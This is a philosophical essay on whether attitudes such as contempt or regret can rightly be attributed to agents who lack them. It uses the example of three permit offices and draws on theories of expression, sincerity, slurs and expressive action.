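# Attributing attitudes that an agent does not hold, on the evidence of behaviour

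## What it is to hold an attitude and to attribute one

To attribute an attitude is to say that someone believes, wants, respects or despises something. People mostly do this on the evidence of behaviour, and they don't limit it to individual people. Voters call a law hostile to immigrants, a newspaper reports that a company wants a merger, and a driver complains that the navigation system thinks the car is in the river. In many such cases it is doubtful whether anyone holds the attitude named. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether these attributions are mistakes or loose talk, or whether some can be right, partly because they mean different things by "attitude", by "right", and by the behaviour on which the attribution rests.

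### What an attitude is

An attitude, in the philosophers' sense, is a mental state directed at something. The attitudes that philosophers have studied most are directed at propositions, which sentences can express and which can be true or false. Belief is the standard example. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe it as the attitude "we have when we regard something as true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that it need not involve reflection, since people believe that they have heads but hardly ever think about it. Hoping, fearing, doubting and intending are also attitudes of this kind, and different people can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, one trader may hope that the permit office is open on Monday, while another, who has not finished the paperwork, fears that it is.

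A desire that doesn't match the facts is unsatisfied, whereas a belief that doesn't match them is mistaken. If the office is shut, someone who believes that it is open has made a mistake, but someone who only wants it to be open has not.

Respect, contempt, love and resentment are also attitudes, but their objects are people, and they fit the propositional pattern less easily. One can read "Jack fears Jill" as short for "Jack fears that Jill will hurt him", though such analyses are controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*. This kind of paraphrase looks even less promising for contempt, because despising a man involves failing to take notice when he speaks, as well as believing that he doesn't matter.

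Anderson and Pildes's law-review article *Expressive Theories of Law* offers a definition that suits attitudes of this kind. They define an attitude towards a person as a set of dispositions to notice certain things about that person, have certain emotions, weigh certain reasons and act on them. In their example, a loving parent sees a toddler poking a key into an electrical outlet, feels alarm, and because of the alarm treats the fact as an urgent reason to step in. A contemptuous person, by contrast, would tend to overlook what the other needs, feel irritation or amusement when the other asks for it, and give the other's interests little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) likewise describes respect as part thought, part feeling and part motivation, and counts contempt as incompatible with it.

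Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) gives an account that may cover both families. It argues that to have any attitude, from believing that a child is wearing red sandals to loving baseball, is mainly to have dispositions that fit the ordinary stereotype of that attitude well enough. These include dispositions to have certain private feelings and thoughts as well as to act in certain ways. On the chief rival view, attitudes depend on what the mind stores. To believe that snow is white, for example, is to have a representation with that content available for use in reasoning and action. The plain definition of an attitude as a mental state directed at something does not favour either view. On both views, no single act amounts to an attitude.

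### Three refusals at one counter

Suppose a town office issues permits to market traders and turns away everyone who comes from the river villages. The story has three versions.

Three hypothetical permit offices refuse applicants from the river villages. In the first, the clerk despises the villagers and refuses them because she thinks they are not worth a permit. In the second, the clerk follows a rule requiring him to refuse any applicant with an address in those villages. He feels no contempt for the villagers and would be glad to have them as neighbours, but he has never asked what the rule is for. In the third, a program has replaced the clerk. It reads the address on the form and prints a refusal. All three offices issue refusal slips with the same wording.

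A villager loses the same permit in every version, but people care a great deal about which version they are in. The philosopher P. F. Strawson explains why in a well-known passage that Hieronymi (2020) takes as a starting point in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*. He observes that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it in contemptuous disregard of my existence, but I will feel a certain kind of resentment only in the second case. People seem to react differently to machines. *How Humans Judge Machines*, which draws on dozens of experiments with people in the United States, found that they judge a machine's action mainly by the harm they perceive in it, and a human being's action by harm and intention in combination. This finding describes how people react and leaves open whether they are right to.

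Whether the program can plausibly be said to hold attitudes depends on what sort of program it is. Few people would attribute any attitude to a few lines of code that check an address against a list. If the office instead uses a language agent (a system that gives a large language model memory and the means to plan and act), the question is disputed. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent arguments that AI systems may have beliefs, desires or agency. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the natural objection that they cannot, because attitudes are mental states and AI systems have no minds. The answer depends largely on one's theory of mind. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, someone who ties beliefs and desires to the particular internal workings of human psychology may deny them to language agents, whereas someone who identifies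 mental states with the states of an abstract computing machine can leave the possibility open.

Most of that dispute concerns belief and desire. If Anderson and Pildes are right that an attitude towards a person includes dispositions to feel, contempt requires more than these. One could accept that the program has beliefs about river villagers and still deny that it could despise them.

### Speaking of the agent and speaking of the act

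A villager who says "she despises us" is making an agent attribution, a claim that the agent holds the attitude. If the villager says instead "that was a contemptuous thing to do", this is an act attribution, a claim that the act expresses contempt, which leaves open whether the agent feels any. People switch between the two without noticing, often during a quarrel.

Blum (2002), in *I'm Not a Racist, But…*, uses the term "categorial drift" for concluding from one racist act that the motive was racist or that the person is a racist. Blum's counterexample is someone who tells a racist joke to fit in, without holding the hostile or belittling attitude that the joke expresses. In a harder case, a white police officer in Boston hung a noose on a black officer's motorcycle as a bizarre joke, apparently without malice. A newspaper reported that the police investigation had found no racism. The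 victim replied that nobody could hang a noose near a black man who knows his history and deny that it means something. The investigators and the victim did not contradict each other if the investigators were speaking of the officer's motives and the victim was speaking of the act.

Blum also distinguishes a motive on one occasion from a settled character trait, and reserves the noun "racist" for people with the trait. In this report, an agent attribution requires only the attitude. But attitudes and character traits are not sharply distinct. Schwitzgebel points out that if an attitude is a bundle of dispositions, it has the same structure as a character trait. Some cases, such as loving children or wanting constant attention, could be classed as either.

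An agent can also hold an attitude that the act does not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on respect gives the example of a teenager who disdains adults but treats her friend's parents with perfect courtesy because she wants the car. The same entry describes uses of "respect" that attribute no attitude to anyone. For example, drivers respect the speed limit when they stay under it, whatever they think of it, and a virus does not respect national borders.

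Which of the two kinds of attribution we make affects what we conclude about the wrong. Some philosophers hold that discrimination is morally bad when the discriminator gives too little weight to reasons that rest on the victims' moral status, and so disrespects them. Thomsen replies in *No Disrespect* that the intuitions behind this view may show only that disrespect reflects badly on the discriminator's character. If Thomsen is right, the clerk's contempt is a reason to think worse of her, but it may not be a reason to think she wronged the villagers more than her rule-following colleague did.

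Someone might call the rulebook clerk's refusals contemptuous for any of three reasons. He may treat the villagers just as a person who despised them would. Such a refusal may have a public meaning in that town, an attitude that the community takes it to express, whatever the clerk has in mind. Or whoever wrote the rule may have despised the villagers, and the clerk is carrying out that person's contempt. This last explanation is not always available, because a rule's makers may feel no contempt either. Anderson and Pildes imagine lawmakers who deny black citizens the vote only to please white constituents, feeling no contempt themselves, and they maintain that the law still expresses contempt.

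### Four standards

To ask whether an attribution is "right" is to ask at least four different things.

1. Is it true? It is if the agent holds the attitude.
2. Is it reasonable? An attribution can be false and still be what the speaker's evidence supports.
3. Is it useful? A speaker may use the language of attitudes to describe or predict what an agent does, without asserting that the agent holds any.
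4. Is it fair? It may be fair to hold an agent to an attitude, by demanding an apology for it or attaching a penalty to it, whatever the facts of the agent's mind.

For the contemptuous clerk the answers will usually agree, but they can differ. A villager who called her contemptuous on her first morning, before she had dealt with anyone, would have been right but would have had no good reason to say it.

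In the example, the rulebook clerk does not despise the villagers, so the claim that he does is false. Whether the claim is reasonable depends on who makes it. A villager who has never heard of the rulebook, and has watched the clerk refuse a dozen neighbours and approve everyone else, has decent evidence for it, but the colleague at the next desk, who works from the same rulebook, does not.

Treating an agent as if it held an attitude can also be useful. An adviser who tells villagers to treat the clerk as though he despised them, and to save the bus fare, will predict his conduct correctly as long as the rule against giving them permits stands. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends a policy of this sort for AI systems. Because nobody is sure how to establish whether they have mental states, one can describe them as adapting their actions "as if" they had beliefs and goals,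 and claim no more than that. But the adviser's policy fails if the office drops the rule, because the clerk will then start issuing permits to villagers, and anyone who still relies on his supposed contempt will stay at home needlessly.

Fairness is the most contentious of the four. Anderson and Pildes think people are answerable for the public meanings of their acts, whatever they sincerely intended. Blum compares an adult who unknowingly makes a racist remark to someone who injures another through negligence, since ignorance is seldom an excuse when an adult could have been expected to know. By that reasoning, the clerk should have asked how his rule was affecting the people in front of him. Blum adds, though, that demeaning a group on purpose is worse than doing it unintentionally, other things being equal, and negligence is a different fault from malice. The villagers may fairly demand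 that the clerk answer for a contemptuous act, but it does not follow that they may fairly treat him as a man who despises them. Anyone who defends treating him that way would have to say what more he has done to deserve it.

The same attribution is therefore false, but reasonable for some speakers to make and useful until the rule changes. Whether it is fair depends on a disputed theory of responsibility. People who argue over whether it is "right" may be answering different questions.

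### What "behaviour alone" can mean

All these attributions start from behaviour, and "on the evidence of behaviour alone" has two senses. In the narrow sense, the behaviour is the few acts an observer has seen. In the wide sense, it is everything the agent would do in any circumstances, including those that never arise.

The two clerks may be indistinguishable in the narrow sense, since each has refused every villager who came to the counter, in the same words. In the wide sense they are quite different. If the rule were removed, he would issue permits the next morning, while she would look for a missing signature as a reason to refuse. If each sat beside a villager at a wedding, the difference would show within minutes. The simple program differs from both, since it would do nothing at a wedding and hardly anything else outside the processing of forms.

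An attitude that doesn't show in an agent's narrow behaviour may still show in its wide behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong. An observer would see no sign of this opinion, but the Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed. However, an observer only ever has a sample of an agent's wide behaviour and must guess at the rest.

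The answer to the main question may depend on which sense of holding an attitude is meant. Everyone agrees that a few observed acts can suggest an attitude the agent lacks. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent could behave in every possible circumstance exactly as a contemptuous person would and still not be contemptuous. Some regard such a complete pattern as a very good sign of the attitude, while others regard it as the attitude itself. Interpretivists hold that to have an attitude is to be an agent whose behaviour is best interpreted by attributing it, which leaves little room for an agent who fits the pattern but lacks the attitude. Schwitzgebel counts private feelings among the dispositions that make up an attitude, so on his view an agent could match the whole outward pattern and still not have all of those dispositions.

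The rulebook clerk is described so that this difficulty does not arise, since he lacks contempt and his wide behaviour confirms it. His case is still puzzling, because the villagers who call his refusals contemptuous seem to have noticed something, and many of them would not withdraw the complaint on learning that he bears them no ill will. Yet contempt is a state of mind, and he is not in it. There may be a standard by which an attribution can be right even though the agent lacks the attitude. If so, we need to know what that standard is and whether it supports a claim about the clerk or only about what he did. If not, the villagers should stop calling the refusals contemptuous once they have read the rulebook. The same choice arises for the program, though it may be unclear whether the program has a mind at all.

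## Expressing an attitude by conventional signs

Suppose the refusal slips at the permit offices begin with the words "We regret". The clerk who despises the river villagers enjoys handing out these slips and feels no regret, but a villager might still report that she had expressed regret. People often express attitudes they do not hold through conventional signs, which include words, gestures such as raising a hat, and ceremonies such as standing when a coffin passes. If it can ever be right to attribute an attitude that the agent lacks, conventional signs are the easiest place to look for an example.

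### Thanking and smiling

A stranger helps you carry a heavy box, and you smile graciously but say nothing. According to Alston's 1965 essay *Expressing*, you have shown that you appreciate the help, but you have not expressed appreciation. The stranger might reproach you for this, but he could hardly do so if you had said "thank you". Similarly, someone who says that Jones "expressed real enthusiasm" for a plan, and then admits that Jones said nothing but had a glow in his eyes, has misdescribed what happened.

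Alston concedes that "her face expressed great determination" is good English, though we would not conclude from it that *she* expressed determination. But he doesn't rest much on usage. His main argument is that looks and words are evidence of feelings for different reasons. A disgusted look is evidence because people who look that way usually are disgusted, just as a certain noise in an engine is evidence of a badly seated valve. The sentence "I'm disgusted" is evidence because English speakers have a rule against saying it in earnest unless one is disgusted.

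We can tell a rule from a mere regularity by what happens when someone departs from it. Alston imagines having a habit of waving his arms whenever he hears a Mozart piano concerto. If he sits still one evening, the habit has merely had an exception, whereas a tennis player who serves from the wrong side loses the serve and may be scolded. Saying "I'm disgusted" is governed by a rule, as the tennis serve is. If a foreigner says it without being disgusted, we correct his English, and if a fluent speaker does, we accuse her of insincerity or of not attending to her words. Nobody teaches beginners the correct use of a disgusted face. We do blame people who fake one to deceive, but someone can also deceive us by disarranging a room to suggest a fight, and no rule connects untidy rooms with fights. We also trust a look less when we learn that it was put on deliberately, whereas we trust the sentence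 less when we learn that it was said absent-mindedly.

To express a feeling in language is to utter something while recognising that a rule requires the speaker to have that feeling. Interjections can express feelings in this way. Someone who greets a plan with "Bully!" (an old-fashioned "Splendid!") cannot intelligibly add that he didn't understand a word of it. Gestures can also express feelings if a community has a rule that people shrug only when indifferent or raise a hand only when they approve.

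We can use this to decide about the refusal slip. If villagers who learned of the clerk's delight would call her a hypocrite, the rule for "we regret" is still in force. If they would think that accusation silly, the phrase has become just a polite way of refusing, and nobody uses it to express regret any more.

Ceremonies are harder to fit into Alston's definition. Mourners who stay seated when the coffin passes will probably be criticised afterwards, so there is a rule, but it may require only that they stand. Someone who stands while thinking about something else breaks no rule that anyone enforces. If so, standing would not express respect on Alston's definition, although that seems to be the purpose of the custom. Alston leaves open the case of a man at a Catholic service who stands when others sit and lounges when they kneel. We would say that he expressed his contempt for the service,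 but it is difficult to say whether any rule makes lounging a sign of contempt. He may be conveying it by his conduct rather than by a sign.

### Whether one can express regret without feeling it

Alston mentions insincerity in passing as "expressing feelings one does not have", as though this were plainly possible. His definition allows it, because a rule still applies to a speaker who breaks it. Others think it is impossible. Knowing is factive, so nobody can know that it is raining if it isn't. If expressing is factive too, nobody can express regret they don't feel.

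In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle argues that a speaker can express an attitude they do not hold. An illocutionary act is something a person does in speaking, such as asserting, promising or apologising. Many of these acts have a sincerity condition, a state of mind that the speaker must be in for the act to be sincere. The condition is belief for an assertion, intention for a promise, and regret for an apology.

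1. Whoever performs an act with a sincerity condition expresses the state of mind that the condition requires.
2. People can perform such acts without being in that state. An insincere apology is still an apology.
3. So people can express states of mind that they are not in.

Few would deny that insincere apologies are apologies, so the argument depends on its opening premise. Green (2007), in *How do speech acts express psychological states?*, quotes an earlier version of it from Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) and observes that Searle used expression to explain speech acts without explaining what expression is.

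Searle offers some linguistic evidence, a form of G. E. Moore's paradox. The sentence "It is raining and I do not believe it" could be true of someone who hasn't looked out of the window, but nobody can sensibly assert it. "It is raining and she does not believe it" is not odd, and neither is "I promised to come, but I did not really intend to". Searle explains the oddity by saying that a person who states that it is raining thereby expresses the belief that it is. Someone who adds "and I do not believe it" disowns the belief they have just expressed.

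Moore's paradox supports the claim that asserting something commits the speaker to believing it, which is slightly different from Searle's premise. A liar who says "It is raining" can't add "and I do not believe it" any more than an honest speaker can, so the oddity can't come from the belief, which the liar lacks. It comes from a commitment that both speakers make. Each entitles hearers to treat them as believing that it is raining, and to complain if the speaker turns out not to believe it. A speaker who adds "I do not believe it" takes back the commitment while making it. "I apologise, but I'm not sorry" fails for the same reason. An utterance can therefore commit a speaker to an attitude that the speaker does not hold, though whether a program that prints "we regret" can commit itself to anything is a separate question. It also remains open whether committing oneself to an attitude is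 the same as expressing it.

Green thinks not. In his book *Self-Expression*, also from 2007, he defines expression by three requirements, which Witek (2021), in *Self-Expression in Speech Acts*, sets out: the person is in the state, and something the person does both signals it and shows it. A signal is a feature that conveys information and that nature or somebody designed for conveying it. The bright skin of a poisonous frog is a signal, and so is the equally bright skin of a harmless frog that mimics it, because signals can misinform. Showing is more demanding, since to show something is to enable others to know it, and the harmless frog cannot enable anyone to know that it is poisonous. A blush, by contrast, shows embarrassment but probably doesn't signal it, because blushing seems to be a by-product of the body's preparing to fight or run away. From this Green can argue:

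1. To express a state of mind, one must show it.
2. One can show only what is there.
3. So one can express only states of mind that one is in.

People sometimes sneer without feeling contempt. Green calls such a sneer "expressive of" contempt. Witek (2021) explains in *The Origins of Meaning and the Nature of Speech Acts* that this means the face has a configuration people typically use when expressing contempt. Being expressive of an attitude is not factive.

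Davis argues in *Expressing, meaning, showing, and intending to indicate* that people sometimes show their states of mind by expressing them, but that expressing does not require showing. He makes expression depend on the speaker's intentions. If intending to indicate regret were enough to express it, an insincere apologiser could express regret, because he intends to indicate it as much as a sincere one does.

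Another puzzle is how anybody could show a belief just by talking, when it is so easy to say something one doesn't believe. Green's answer is that people who assert what they don't believe risk their credibility. *Self-expression, expressiveness, and sincerity* replies that these risks only give hearers a reason to think that the speaker has the belief. On that view, the sincerity of what someone says shows their state of mind. The reply seems right, because a liar runs the same risks. However, it counts only against Green's explanation of how speech can show a belief, and doesn't support the claim that the liar expresses one.

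### An apology, an actor and a funeral march

A boy kicks his sister, his mother makes him apologise, and he says "I'm sorry" without being sorry. On Searle's view the boy has expressed regret, but on Green's he has only appeared to, while openly showing a commitment to being sorry. Witek suggests that, similarly, a person who openly puts on a scowl without being angry shows a commitment to being angry.

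English usage partly supports both sides. "He expressed regret, but he didn't feel any" sounds natural, but "He expressed his regret, but he didn't have any" does not. Searle says that an insincere speaker expresses "a belief", while Green defines what it is for someone to express *her* state of mind. Part of the disagreement may be due to this use of the possessive.

But Searle puts apologies in a class of acts whose whole point is to express a state of mind. The boy isn't trying to inform his sister that he kicked her, since she already knows. If he hasn't expressed regret, he hasn't done what an apology is for. Yet his sister can accept the apology, and can quote it back at him the next time he kicks her. Someone who sides with Green could answer that she is holding him to his commitment, and that she would still be right to say he never expressed any regret of his own.

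The two views do not conflict in the same way over an actor's rage. When an actor playing a king shouts "I hate you!" at the actor playing his son, he hasn't told anybody that he hates them, just as an actor who makes a promise on stage owes nobody anything. Searle's principle covers people who perform speech acts, so it does not imply that the actor expresses hatred. On Green's view the actor expresses none because he feels none, though his voice and face are expressive of it. The audience would not accuse him of insincerity either. Alston allows that the rules for earnest speech don't apply when people are being ironical or giving examples, and acting presumably belongs with these. The king, however, does hate his son in the story, and on either view he expresses that hatred.

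A pianist in excellent spirits might play a funeral march at a rehearsal and joke with the page-turner between phrases. She performs no speech act, so she violates no sincerity condition. Green would call the music expressive of sadness. He suggests that people attribute feelings to works of art partly because they sense a match between things of different kinds, here a pattern of sound and a feeling. Witek reports a similar view from the philosopher Marina Bakalova, who holds that music can be expressive of feelings that its composer or performer does not intend to express. A listener who correctly calls the march sad would be wrong to attribute that sadness to the pianist.

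The march can correctly be called sad even if nobody is sad, but this gives little support to the villagers' complaint. They are complaining about something a person did to them, whereas calling a march sad is not a complaint about the pianist. Alston mentions a musical case that is closer to a personal act. We want to say that Beethoven expressed, and did not merely show, his sense of triumph over his deafness in his Ninth Symphony. Yet no rule makes that symphony a sign of triumph in the way that a rule makes "thank you" a sign of gratitude, and Alston admits that he cannot deal with such cases.

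### The act and the words

Searle and Green disagree about only one of the three cases, the apology, and a distinction drawn by Dorit Bar-On looks as though it might reconcile them. When you meet an old friend, you might say "It's so great to see you". You could instead hug her, or say "I'm so glad to see you", which has a different meaning because it is about you rather than the meeting. Each would express the same joy. In *Expression and Meaning*, Bar-On therefore separates the act of expressing, which a person performs, from the product or vehicle the person uses. Some vehicles are natural, such as a laugh, and others are conventional, such as a thumbs-up or a tip of the hat. People express states of mind, whereas sentences express propositions in virtue of their meanings.

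One might then say that Searle is right about the words produced and Green about the act of expressing. "I'm sorry" are words for expressing regret, whoever says them, but the boy who says them without feeling regret does not express it.

This settlement fails. Searle's claim is about the speaker, so it is already about acts, and Bar-On does not simply accept Green's view of acts. Tumulty (2011), in *Modeling Expressing on Demonstrating*, points out that Bar-On treats "express" as a success verb, one that applies only if the thing expressed is there, yet wants someone who says "I'm so sorry" without regret to have performed an expressive act. According to Tumulty, Bar-On deals with this tension by appealing to an interpreter. Others may be able to make sense of what a speaker does only by mentioning a state of mind, even if the speaker is insincere and not in that state. Bar-On's distinction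 settles whether the words are words of regret, but the dispute about the act remains.

Tumulty's point about interpretation also explains why it can be correct to mention an attitude that nobody has. We can describe watering eyes without mentioning sorrow, but to describe a person as weeping, even one who is pretending, we need to mention sorrow or something like it. In the same way, we cannot adequately describe or explain what the boy did without mentioning regret, even though he had none. He used the words with which people express regret, and that is why his mother let him go.

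### Slurs

The boy knows what "I'm sorry" conveys and chooses to convey it. Slurs, words that disparage people as members of a group, raise a harder question, because some people who use them deny that they meant to convey anything bad. Suppose a man uses a slur to fit in with his friends, like the man in Blum's example who tells a racist joke, and a woman who grew up with the same word uses it in the belief that it is a plain description. If neither of them feels any contempt, do they still express it?

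Searle's principle does not settle whether using a slur expresses contempt. Someone who uses a slur to say who has moved in next door is making an assertion, and the sincerity condition of an assertion is belief. If the speaker also expresses contempt, it must be because of the word.

A slur's power to disparage does not depend on the speaker's own attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* calls this "expressive autonomy". A man who uses a slur for Italians while declaring that he loves them still insults them, and a speaker cannot make a slur for Jews harmless by announcing that he just means "Jews". Jennifer Hornsby, quoted in Glezakos's *Words Gone Sour?*, concludes that in a shared language a speaker who uses certain words expresses contempt "whether or not she herself feels contempt". The reasoning is that a community, not the individual speaker, fixes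 what its words mean, so if contempt is part of what a slur means, anyone who uses the slur expresses contempt.

Glezakos applies this reasoning to a bill passed by the Washington state legislature in 2002 that described "Oriental" as pejorative and prohibited its future use in publicly funded materials. A legislative aide said that many people who used the word had not realised it had negative connotations. Some refused to believe it even after seeing dictionary entries and historical evidence. Glezakos holds that their good intentions make no difference, because if demeaning attitudes have generally accompanied a word for some group, those attitudes are part of what anyone who uses it expresses.

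Both steps in this reasoning are open to doubt. Some theorists deny that slurs have any specifically derogatory content, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Even if a slur means something contemptuous, it doesn't follow that everyone who utters it expresses contempt. A witness in court who repeats what the attacker shouted utters the word with its full meaning, but nobody would say she had expressed contempt for the victim.

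On a rival account, expressing contempt for a group requires an action that both manifests contempt and endorses it. The witness endorses nothing, and so does not express contempt. The account also distinguishes a patient who tells her therapist in dismay, "I hate gay people", from a bigot who says the same thing, because the patient is disclosing a hatred she wants to lose, while the bigot endorses his. The man who uses the slur to fit in is still to blame on this account, because he publicly endorses contempt, as a liar publicly endorses a belief, and that endorsement is why using the slur helps him fit in with his friends.

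The difficulty is with "manifests". If people can manifest only attitudes that they have, as Green holds about showing, then this man manifests no contempt, and the account wrongly implies that he doesn't express any. If manifesting contempt just means displaying it, then whether he expresses contempt depends almost entirely on the endorsement. The account is then close to Searle's, since it implies that people express whatever attitudes they publicly commit themselves to.

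The two accounts seem to disagree about the woman who takes the slur for a plain description. If the shared language determines what she expresses, she expresses contempt just as a bigot does. But it is hard to see how she could endorse contempt by using a word she thinks is neutral. It seems better to say that she has used a contemptuous word, and people have good reason to object to it, but she has not yet committed herself to contempt. This changes once somebody explains the word to her. If she goes on using it, she at least knows how others will take it, and she can no longer answer them just by pointing to her feelings.

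In *The Expression of Hate in Hate Speech*, Marques holds that anyone who uses a slur, including the man who wants to fit in, presupposes that contempt for the group is fitting. An emotion can fit its object or fail to, as fear fits box jellyfish, which can kill people, but not daisies. Contempt fits someone only if that person is beneath equal consideration as a person, which may be true of nobody. If listeners don't challenge the speaker's presupposition, they come to take it for granted too.

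Marques supports this with an example in which someone says that a man likes Fox News, using a slur for white people to refer to him. Listeners may agree that he likes Fox News and that the speaker despises white people, and still reject the remark. So they are rejecting the suggestion that white people deserve contempt, not a claim about the speaker's state of mind. A speaker can suggest this without feeling contempt, much as a zookeeper can warn visitors that a snake is deadly without being afraid of it. Marques therefore thinks it is a mistake to infer from a speaker's lack of hate that the speech expresses none.

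If that is correct, a person who tells the man "that was a contemptuous thing to say" is right, even if the man truthfully protests that he despises nobody. "You despise us" would be false, though a stranger who had heard only the slur could reasonably believe it. The villagers cannot use this argument against the rulebook clerk, because even if his refusals express contempt, they do not do so by a conventional sign. He has not called the villagers names or made a rude gesture, and the slip he hands them expresses regret, if anything.

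## Enacting an attitude through conduct

A guest arrives with two heavy suitcases, and her host's three grown sons watch her carry them upstairs. No rule makes sitting still a sign of anything, but she will take it as a lack of consideration. To enact an attitude is to treat someone the way that attitude would lead one to treat them, through conduct rather than a conventional sign. The villagers' complaint about the rulebook clerk is about an attitude enacted in this way. Whether the complaint can be right depends on how conduct conveys an attitude and whether the agent has to hold it.

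### Realising an attitude

Charles Taylor argued in his essay "Action as Expression" (1979) that an action can embody a state of mind and make it recognisable. Anderson and Pildes, who build on Taylor, give the example of a father who never pays attention to his daughter's interests or counts them as a reason to help her. We would say that he doesn't love her, however warmly he talks about her. If he does help her out of love, his help makes the love real and doesn't just report a love that was already complete without it. Bowden (2017) extends the idea in *Joint action and the expression of shared intentions*, arguing that people who act together shape and clarify their shared intention as they act.

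Taylor had explained what he meant by expression in a 1978 essay, which the blogger ericdanewalker quotes and develops in *The Logic of Expressivity*. If I see your car parked outside, I infer that you are in your office, but if I open the door, I see you. Observing an expression is like opening the door. We see a friend's personality in the way she laughs, talks and crosses the street. These are not just clues to her personality, because there is no more direct way to observe it.

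This is more convincing about a friend of twenty years than about a clerk met only once. ericdanewalker allows that people may need long training to recognise what an expression makes visible, but no training would enable a villager to tell from one refusal whether the clerk despises her, since a kind man could have refused her in the same words. But Taylor's account does explain why conduct can reveal an attitude that nobody is trying to convey. In another of Anderson and Pildes's examples, a shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to get away with a purse, even though she wants to hide it.

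### Two reasons for staying away from the hospital

Anderson and Pildes hold that to express an attitude through action is to act on the reasons the attitude gives. They adapt an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A woman decides not to visit her mother in hospital because she has an infection that her mother might catch. Another woman stays away from her own mother to spare herself unpleasantness. Both have done the same type of thing, but only the second has been callous, because she treated avoiding unpleasantness as a reason not to see her mother. The goal itself is not at fault, since it would be a perfectly good reason for not watching television.

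On this view, an attitude comes with rules about what to count as a reason for what. A loving person follows the rules of love, usually without thinking about them, and doesn't have to aim to express love. Anderson and Pildes compare these rules to grammar, which constrains how we speak but doesn't tell us to produce as many grammatical sentences as we can. Acting benevolently means trying to help, so someone who is mainly trying to be benevolent has the wrong goal.

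Anderson and Pildes add that it can be wrong to stay away callously even if one ought to stay away. Suppose the woman who dreads the ward has the infection too, but gives it no thought. She stays away, exactly as a loving daughter would, but she is still callous, and an observer could not tell this just by watching who visits the hospital.

T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that what an action means depends on the agent's reasons for doing it. *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy* (Chipp-Miller and Davia 2026) concludes from this that we sometimes wrong people by giving them new reasons to do what they were going to do anyway. Suppose a woman takes soup to a sick neighbour every Friday out of friendship, and the neighbour's son, meaning well, begins to pay her for it. She still brings the soup, but she has lost some control over what bringing it can mean.

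One might object that if friendship still moves her, her reason is the same, and therefore, on Scanlon's own view, so is the meaning of what she does. The son would then only have made her friendship harder to see. But he has also taken away her ability to bring the soup without the question of money arising. Handing the money back would be a different gesture, and possibly a rude one.

The permit office's rulebook similarly gives every clerk a reason to turn villagers away that has nothing to do with their worth. A clerk who despises the villagers can now refuse them for the same reason as a colleague who likes them.

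### Stroking a dead person's clothes

People do some things out of emotion for no apparent reason, which is a problem for the claim that expressing an attitude means acting on its reasons. Rosalind Hursthouse drew attention to these acts in 1991 and called them "arational". People jump for joy, stroke the clothes of a loved one who has died, or jealously stab out the eyes in a rival's picture. The agent does these things intentionally but not for a reason, and would not have done them without being gripped by an emotion. Such acts need not be irrational. A football fan who leaps up when the ball goes in doesn't believe that leaping will achieve anything, and according to Hursthouse, his joy fully explains the leap.

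Some philosophers reply that the fan did have a reason, since he wanted to jump and believed that moving his legs in that way would be jumping. Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, objects that this explains almost nothing, because it doesn't tell us why he wanted to jump. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* goes further and argues that pairs of beliefs and desires are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. Nor do people do these things mainly to calm themselves or to inform others, since a person who covers her face in shame may do it in the dark, where no one can see her.

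Bennett nevertheless thinks that many such acts have reasons, and gives an example from his own family. When his grandfather died, the funeral director asked whether Bennett and his brothers would carry the coffin or leave it to the staff. They carried it. Custom and their mother's unspoken wish were both considerations. But following custom alone would have been mere conformity, and their mother's wish seemed reasonable to them only because they shared her sense that carrying the coffin was right. Bennett thinks they carried it because doing so did justice to what their grandfather had meant to them, and not as a means to anything else.

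In *The Problem of Expressive Action* (2021), Bennett calls considerations of this kind expressive reasons and distinguishes them from reasons of self-interest, duty or good consequences. An agent can be badly wrong about expressive reasons. In the *Iliad*, Achilles drags Hector's corpse behind his chariot because Hector killed Patroclus, whom Achilles loved. We can understand how that might have seemed the thing to do, even if we do not approve of it. If grief had simply overpowered Achilles, as a seizure might, we would not understand his act in this way.

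Bennett is persuasive about the coffin but less so about the football fan, who might not think of himself as doing justice to a goal. Bennett doesn't claim to explain everything people do out of emotion. He suggests that fear, for example, may serve to protect us rather than to mark what is important.

On Hursthouse's conditions, nobody can perform an arational act without feeling the relevant emotion. A widow who feels nothing, and strokes her husband's coat because a photographer has asked her to, does not meet them. Acting for an expressive reason doesn't require feeling the emotion at the time. A grandson who feels numb on the day of the funeral can still carry the coffin because his grandfather deserves it. He doesn't feel grief, but he hardly lacks respect, since he is treating his grandfather's importance as a reason to act. His case shows that people can enact an attitude without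 having the usual feelings at the time, but not that they can enact an attitude they do not hold.

### Coming from the attitude or matching it

"He treated me with contempt" suggests that the man felt contempt, while "He treated me like dirt" suggests little about what he felt. The idea of treating someone the way contempt would lead one to treat them is similarly ambiguous. On a causal reading, the conduct must come from contempt, but on a pattern reading, it need only match what contempt would produce.

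If the causal reading is right, nobody can enact an attitude they lack, just as on Green's view nobody can express one. But conduct can result from an attitude without enacting it. Anderson and Pildes mention that excitement makes some people with narcolepsy fall asleep, and their sleep does not express excitement. Similarly, suppose the contemptuous clerk doesn't bother to read the villagers' forms properly and so grants a few permits by mistake. The permits result from her contempt, but granting them is not contemptuous. A defender of the causal reading has to add that the attitude must cause the conduct by supplying the agent's reasons for it. The clerk enacts contempt when she refuses a villager a permit because the villager's livelihood doesn't matter to her.

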